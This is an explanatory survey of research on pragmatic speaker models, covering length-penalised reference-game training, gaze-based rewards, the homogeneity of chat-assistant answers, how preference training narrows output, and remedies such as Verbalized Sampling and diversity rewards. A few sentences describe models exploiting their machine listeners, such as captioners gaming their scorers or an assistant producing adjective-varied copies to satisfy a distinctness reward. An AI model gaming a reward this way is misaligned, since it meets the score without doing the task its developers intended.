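*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tests a model speaker with and without a penalty for length. It uses games in which a speaker repeatedly describes the same four pictures to one listener. People soon shorten their descriptions in such games, but earlier work had found that large models keep repeating detailed ones. For each turn, Gemma-3-12B wrote four descriptions, and a model listener guessed the picture from each. Training then made the shortest successful description more likely than every longer or unsuccessful one. For example, if descriptions of 5 and 9 words succeed and those of 3 and 12 words fail, training favors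 the 5-word description over the other three. This method avoids having to choose how much weight to give length relative to success.

With human listeners and photographs, the speaker trained for both success and brevity shortened its messages by 41% over a game while its success rose by about 15%. By the fourth time a photograph came up, people answered this speaker 52% faster. Speakers rewarded only for success were more accurate overall, but their messages grew 7% longer over a game. Speakers rewarded only for brevity produced short messages that communicated less well.

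The gains carried over to people even though the listener in training was a model. Training began with an ordinary language model and photographs of familiar things, which probably made private codes between speaker and listener less likely.

Wright and Suhr (2026), in *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, took the signal from how a listener searches. When people hear a description, their eyes move around the picture, and the useful words are the ones that bring them closer to the object. Wright and Suhr trained a model to predict these movements from 16,982 recordings of people's gaze. This simulated listener then supplied the reward for a speaker based on Molmo-7B, an open vision-language model. In the most successful reward for brevity, word t earns

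r_t = [d(g_t−1) − d(g_t)] / d(g_0)

where g_t is the point the listener is looking at after word t, g_0 is the starting point, and d is the distance to the target's box. Suppose the gaze starts 400 pixels away, "bottom" brings it to 150 and "left" brings it into the box. The two words earn 0.625 and 0.375. Adding up the rewards for a whole description gives 1 − d(g_T)/d(g_0), where T is the last word, so the total can never exceed 1 however long the text is. A word that doesn't move the gaze earns nothing.

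They compared this with rewarding every word in a description if the listener ended up at the target, and with rewarding every word if it landed there at any point. They also ran versions with an ordinary Molmo listener that pointed at its best guess. People heard the descriptions read aloud and clicked on the object.

| Speaker | Words | People found the object | Seconds to find it |
|---|---|---|---|
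| Molmo before training | 15.4 | 75.2% | 8.2 |
| Final success, ordinary listener | 18.1 | 86.0% | 8.8 |
| Success at any point, ordinary listener | 24.4 | 85.0% | 11.3 |
| Success at any point, gaze listener | 9.5 | 80.0% | 7.0 |
| Progress towards the target, ordinary listener | 4.4 | 73.9% | 5.0 |
| Progress towards the target, gaze listener | 4.0 | 75.5% | 5.1 |
| People | 3.4 | 92.5% | 3.9 |

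Rewarding success with an ordinary listener gave the most accurate machine descriptions and also the longest. This is the clearest evidence that a listener score without a length penalty makes overlong text longer. Rewarding success at any point in the description worsens the lengthening, since every further word gives the listener another chance to identify the target. No trained speaker became more accurate while keeping its descriptions as short as people's. Descriptions of 4.0 words barely changed the success rate, and raising it to 80.0% took 9.5 words.

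The gaze data contributed less than the form of the reward. Rewarding progress with the ordinary listener shortened descriptions almost as much as with the gaze listener, and the 1.6-point difference in success could be chance, with 800 test descriptions per speaker. Gaze did make the wording more like people's, as only the speaker trained on progress with the gaze listener relied mostly on position.

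This advantage did not appear when a model was the listener. Wright and Suhr combined success and length into one distance from human performance, where 0 means equal to people and 1.41 is Molmo's score before training. With Qwen2.5-VL as the listener, the two speakers trained on progress scored 0.86 (ordinary listener) and 0.87 (gaze listener). With people as listeners, they scored 1.08 and 0.99.

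The shortest descriptions sometimes leave out too much. For a bowl of sauce, a person wrote "bowl on bottom left", while the speaker trained on progress wrote only "Bottom-left". Naming the bowl adds no reward once the simulated gaze is inside the box, but a listener looking at the correct corner may still need the word to know what to click on.

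## Sameness among chat assistants

In a reference game, each object needs its own description, but a request for a café name or a poem has thousands of good answers, so a chat assistant can give almost everyone the same fluent, relevant reply. This homogeneity is visible only when someone compares many answers.

### Fifty answers to one request

For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 requests from WildChat, a set of real conversations between people and chatbots. The requests are in English, at most 200 characters long, and have no single right answer. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS 2025, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026), and was revised in October 2026.

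Researchers drew 50 answers from each model for each test request. They turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were. Unrelated texts score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from two different models had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82.

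Another test pooled the answers of 25 models, took the 50 most similar answers to each request and counted how many models had produced them. If each model had its own way of answering, all 50 would come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In the best-known example, a request for a metaphor involving time, Jiang and colleagues found one cluster of answers around "time is a river" and a secondary one around "time is a weaver".

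### How similar answers should be

To interpret a similarity of 0.8, Jiang and colleagues compared it with the similarity between answers to different requests, which is about 0.11. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that anyone's answers to the same request would be more alike than answers to different ones. An introduction to an invented religion and a paragraph about doubling the oxygen in the air have little in common, whoever writes them.

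Their stricter comparison uses answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8, compared with at least 61% of all pairs of answers to the same request in the original study. Part of the measured sameness therefore comes from answering the same question in the same chat style, but the share above 0.8 in the original study is still two to three times as high as the share among pairs with different ideas.

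If the 25 models were interchangeable, the 50 most similar answers would come from about 22 of them. The actual count of eight is closer to what we would expect if the models had separate styles.

Schaeffer and colleagues then repeated the metaphor test with 15 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and had a language model label what each answer compared time to. They used the same method to label 2,150 answers from 43 open models, which the original team had shared.

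| Comparison | 750 new answers | 2,150 original answers |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

(An answer can contain several comparisons, and 132 of the new answers offered several metaphors to choose from.) So the two-cluster description is wrong, but it understates the sameness in this example. If two people each received one of the original answers at random, both would read about a river 81% of the time. Time is also a favourable example for the claim of sameness, because it was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues fixed in advance, which included love, travel and food.

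Neither team compared the models with people. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a model that copied them faithfully might also do so very often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers through crowdsourcing but discarded the data because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### The reward model as a listener

Developers turn a language model into a chat assistant partly by training it on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant then learns to give answers with a high reward R(u). A penalty keeps it close to the original language model, S0:

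maximise: average R(u) − β × KL(S, S0)

KL measures how far the assistant's probabilities S have moved from the original ones, and β sets how much that movement costs.

Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*, shows that this objective is the pragmatic speaker under another name. Treat the reward as a listener's verdict on whether text u conveys the speaker's intention i:

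L(i | u) ∝ exp(R(u) / β)

Dividing the training objective by β then turns it into minimising the distance between S and

S1(u | i) ∝ S0(u | i) × L(i | u)

This formula multiplies a base speaker by a listener, with an informativity weight of 1. A small β makes the listener more decisive. Sampling several drafts and choosing the best with a reward model approximates the same speaker, as the caption rerankers did. *CRAFT* (2026) extends the formula to several speakers who each have only part of the information.

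Preference training therefore makes an assistant only as specific as its raters want it to be. It rewards vivid answers if raters prefer them to bland ones, and familiar answers if raters prefer those.

Unlike a listener in a reference game, the reward model also can't tell which other intentions a text would suit. Nguyen describes a full listener as a table with a row for each intention and a column for each text, and the reward model fills in only the row for the intended meaning. A full listener's probabilities in each column must add up to 1, so a text that fits every request gets a small probability for each. Rewards have no such limit, so "It depends on your goals" could earn a high reward for every request. In the caption experiments, a listener that ignored the other nine pictures brought almost no gain over the ordinary captioner.

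### How small preferences become near-certainties

Suppose 13 of 25 raters prefer metaphor A and 12 prefer metaphor B. Reward models usually treat the log odds of a preference as the difference in reward, so A's reward should be higher by log(13/12), or 0.08. If the original model found A and B equally likely and β is 0.02, the trained assistant gives A exp(0.08/0.02) = 55 times the probability of B. It answers with A 98% of the time, although the raters were almost evenly split. This happens even though the reward is accurate and the assistant has reached the optimum.

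Real reward models are much less accurate on such requests. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgments on 50 requests. For each request, 25 people rated each of 15 answers from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. The raters often disagreed about which answer was better.

On the 500 pairs, the best of six leading reward models correlated with people's preferences at 0.40, and the other five correlated at 0.05 to 0.25. Scores derived from the perplexity of ordinary language models, which were not trained to predict preferences, correlated at 0.31 to 0.46. For the 60% of pairs that people found closest in quality, the best reward model's correlation fell to 0.21 and the others' fell to between 0 and 0.15.

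Some of this fall is unavoidable, since there is little preference to predict when people like two answers about equally. But a reward model still scores one of them higher, and by the arithmetic above, a difference of 0.08 becomes near-certainty. The choice between them may then reflect only the reward model's errors.

### A preference for the typical

The tie-break may also lean in one direction. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters favour familiar text, because people tend to like what they have met before and trust what is easy to read. They model the reward as

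R(u) = true quality + α × log S0(u) + noise

where S0(u) is the probability of the text under the original model and stands for how typical it is. Putting this into the speaker's equation gives

S(u) ∝ S0(u)^γ × exp(true quality / β), with γ = 1 + α/β

Any α above zero makes γ larger than 1. Among answers of equal quality, the assistant then behaves like the original model at a temperature of 1/γ.

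Suppose the original model gives the river metaphor a probability of 30% and seventy others 1% each, and all of them are equally good. If α equals β, γ is 2, so each probability is squared. The river's score is 0.09 and the other seventy scores add up to 0.007, so the river's probability rises to 93%.

This would also explain why different companies' assistants agree. If two original models both have these probabilities, they give the same metaphor about 10% of the time. After the squaring, they agree 86% of the time. This can happen without the companies sharing any preference data, as long as their raters have similar tastes and their original models have the same favourite.

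To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a set of answers that people rated for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness and checked whether the more typical answer got the higher helpfulness rating. It tended to, and α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which language model supplied the probabilities, with a margin of error of 0.07.

The estimate shows a preference for typical text, but that preference may not be a bias. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful. Crowdworkers' ratings of GPT-2's continuations also rose with probability, up to a point. Output narrows whatever the reason for the preference, because any reward that rises with probability makes γ larger than 1. The reason does matter for a remedy, since removing a preference for clarity would make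 the answers worse. The fitted values also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because they are based on log probability per word and the formula uses the probability of the whole text.

### Is preference training the cause?

Comparisons of models before and after training support the charge. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Kirk and colleagues (2024), who found that preference training reduced variety compared with supervised fine-tuning, the earlier stage in which a model imitates example answers. Zhang and colleagues cite West and Potts (2025), who found that the output of tuned models varies much less than that of the base models they come from. The argument from γ gives a mechanism for this loss of variety.

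*The Price of Format*, by Yun, An and colleagues, traces part of the sameness to the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's. It found that these markers restrict what a model produces in story completion and free-form writing, and that the sameness persists at high temperatures. *PRISM* (2026), a recent attempt at a remedy, notes that post-training data and learned weights can shape the loss of variety, as can the decoding method. Post-training includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so this doesn't show which of them is responsible.

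Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open. Their candidate explanations include shared pretraining data, memorisation and contamination as well as preference training, and they plan to test base models and models from each training stage. That experiment would separate the explanations much better than the present evidence does. If base models produced the river metaphor 80% of the time, preference training could explain little of the sameness.

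The sameness persists in newer models. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, some as recent as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average similarity within each model of 0.805, about the same as in the original study.

### A metaphor about time

Scoring replies by mutual information stopped chatbots from saying "I don't know", because a listener could not guess the message from that reply. Suppose the request is "Write a metaphor about time", and the listener has to pick it out from a thousand other requests, including metaphors about love and recipes for soup, using only the reply. Would the same score steer an assistant away from comparing time to a river?

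| Answer | Assistant's probability | Listener's probability for the right request | Other assistants' probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Time is a river" | 0.80 | 99% | 0.85 |
| "Time is a pickpocket" | 0.05 | 99% | 0.03 |
| "Time is an unpaid invoice" | 0.001 | 95% | 0.0001 |

A listener can infer the request almost perfectly from the stock answer, the river. The invoice is slightly less informative because a listener might take it for a metaphor about debt. The river therefore scores highest at every informativity weight, and raising the weight can only increase its lead.

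Unlike "I don't know", "Time is a river" fits only one request. It is dull only compared with the other answers people receive to that request, and the listener's alternatives do not include those answers.

### Which alternatives would penalise sameness

The alternatives could be other users, in which case the listener would have to work out which of twenty people who sent the same request an answer was for. If the assistant knows only the request, the listener will be right one time in twenty whatever the assistant writes. If it knows that one user bakes bread and another fishes, the score favours metaphors about dough for the baker and nets for the fisherman. This is the persona listener applied to the user, and like that method, it would probably lead the assistant to work the known facts into every reply.

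Comparing an answer with other samples from the same model is more direct. Each of the twenty requests gets a hidden number from 1 to 20, which the assistant sees and the listener tries to recover from the answer. If all twenty answers use the same river metaphor, the listener gives the right number a probability of 1/20. If the answer for number 7 uses a metaphor that no other answer uses, that probability is 1, and its log rises by log 20, or about 3.0.

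Switching to the new metaphor also lowers the base speaker's term. If the new metaphor's probability is 1% and the river's is 80%, the term falls by log 80, or about 4.4, and the switch raises the total score only when the informativity weight is above roughly 1.5. With the river at 30%, as in the untrained model above, a weight of 1.2 would be enough. Preference training therefore narrows the choice of metaphor and also makes that narrowing harder to undo.

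If the listener sees the exact wording of each answer, the assistant can satisfy it without any new ideas. The assistant could write twenty answers about a river, each with a different adjective, and the listener could identify each answer's number from its adjective. Captioning models exploited their machine listeners in much the same way. To encourage new ideas, the listener would have to receive only the idea of each answer, which requires a reliable way to tell when two answers share the same idea.

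Other assistants could also serve as the alternatives. Dividing the assistant's probabilities by the other assistants' gives 0.94 for the river, 1.7 for the pickpocket and 10 for the invoice. Choosing the highest ratio gives everyone who asks the invoice. The assistant then differs from its competitors, but the answers its own users get are as alike as before. Contrastive decoding discards answers less than a tenth as probable as the top one, which would leave only the river.

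A score that depends only on the request can change which answer ranks highest, but a search for the best answer will still return the same one each time that request is made. Varied answers require something that differs each time, such as a fact about the user, a hidden number or random sampling from a distribution that is still broad.

Whether a more distinctive answer helps the person asking depends on the task. A café owner needs a name that other cafés don't have. Someone who wants a metaphor for a wedding speech may be happiest with a familiar one, such as the river, though readers and the culture lose when everyone uses it. Jiang and colleagues worry about this wider loss, in which repeated exposure to similar answers narrows how people write and think.

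### Asking for a distribution

Verbalized Sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, changes the prompt instead of the score. The user asks the model for five answers drawn at random from the full range of possible answers, with a probability for each. In one variant, the user asks only for unusual answers, each with a probability below 0.10.

Verbalized Sampling asks a model for several responses with their probabilities. The reasoning is that a narrowed model still gives the most typical response to any prompt. For "tell me a joke about coffee", that is one particular joke, but for a request for several jokes with their probabilities, it is a spread of jokes, which may resemble the spread in the pretraining data. In one test, models asked directly for the names of US states kept returning states such as California and Texas. With Verbalized Sampling, the probabilities that Claude 4 Sonnet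 stated were close to how often each state appears in a large collection of web text.

For poems, stories and jokes, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as direct requests. Human ratings rose by 25.7%, and the answers recovered 66.8% of the base model's variety. Zhang and colleagues report no loss of factual accuracy or safety, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. Quality drops when the model has to list too many answers at once, so they kept the lists short and repeated the request.

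A tuned model that can still produce two thirds of the base model's variety has kept its other answers but no longer gives them by default. That would be equally true if the chat template or supervised fine-tuning had caused the sameness, so these results don't identify the cause.

A plain request for many answers may work as well. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the two approaches on questions with many acceptable answers, and measured how much of the full set a model covered with up to 50 answers.

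| Request | Llama 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request for all answers | 88.6% | 89.8% |
| The same, with probabilities | 89.8% | 84.3% |
| Plain request, as a system prompt | 72.0% | 68.1% |
| Verbalized Sampling's original system prompt | 79.2% | 68.6% |

A system prompt is a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. Asking for probabilities helped Llama in both the system prompt and the user's message, but for GPT-4o it made little difference in one position and worsened results in the other. The instruction's position mattered more than whether it asked for probabilities. However, this test counts acceptable answers in one long list, so it doesn't measure whether separate users would get different poems.

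The application also has to pick one of the five answers at random or let the user choose. If it always shows the answer with the highest stated probability, users will get the river again.

### Rewording the request

Jiang and colleagues also tried min-p sampling, a different sampler, and found that it left most of the sameness in place. Schaeffer and colleagues quote the paper as concluding that the remedy must come from how developers train models. They reply that one sampler's failure is not evidence about other methods, and that no one had shown that min-p sampling increases variety. Alternatives to the river metaphor also appear in ordinary output, though rarely, so a method that needs less work than changing the training could make them more common.

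Five rewordings of the prompt were tested on 12 topics and 15 models. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. With that prompt, the variety of the pooled answers more than tripled, from 13.8 to 44.8, on a measure of how many different directions their embeddings point in.

The ideas changed less than the embeddings did. A language model sorted the answers by their central idea. Among the answers it could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the share it could not classify rose from 20% to around 40%, and the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the answers were still good, so the unclassified ones may be original or just obscure.

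### Rewarding difference in training

Reinforcement learning can reward variety directly. The assistant writes several answers to one request, and each answer receives one reward for its quality and another for how much it differs from the rest. The other answers act as the distractors, as in the game with hidden numbers.

How the two rewards combine matters a great deal. Suppose a scorer gives each answer marks from 0 to 1.

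| Answer | Quality | Distinctness | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another river | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| A pickpocket | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0 |

If an answer's score is the sum of its quality and its difference from other answers, gibberish scores higher than a decent answer about a river. If the score is the product of the two, gibberish scores zero because it has no quality.

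*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) trains a model with explicit mode tokens, special markers that each correspond to a different way of answering, so that a developer can ask for variety by changing the marker. The paper measures ability and variety together, because most earlier evaluations measured only one of them, and a gain in variety could hide a loss of ability.

*PRISM* also gives developers a control for getting different answers, but its main purpose is to help with further training. A model that learns by trial and error makes little progress if it keeps trying the same solution. In mathematics and coding, *PRISM* kept the attempts varied during reinforcement learning, whereas a model that started from standard supervised fine-tuning collapsed. Developers therefore have a practical reason to care about variety even if users don't complain about sameness.

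All these rewards depend on a measure of difference, and the available measures are weak. Embeddings of a river and a thief have a similarity of about 0.7, although the ideas are quite different. A reward based on embeddings could therefore be almost as high for a reworded river metaphor as for a new one. Language models that judge other models' answers tend to favour text like their own. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a classifier trained on people's judgments of which answers are essentially the same. It scored 0.81 on new answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with people.
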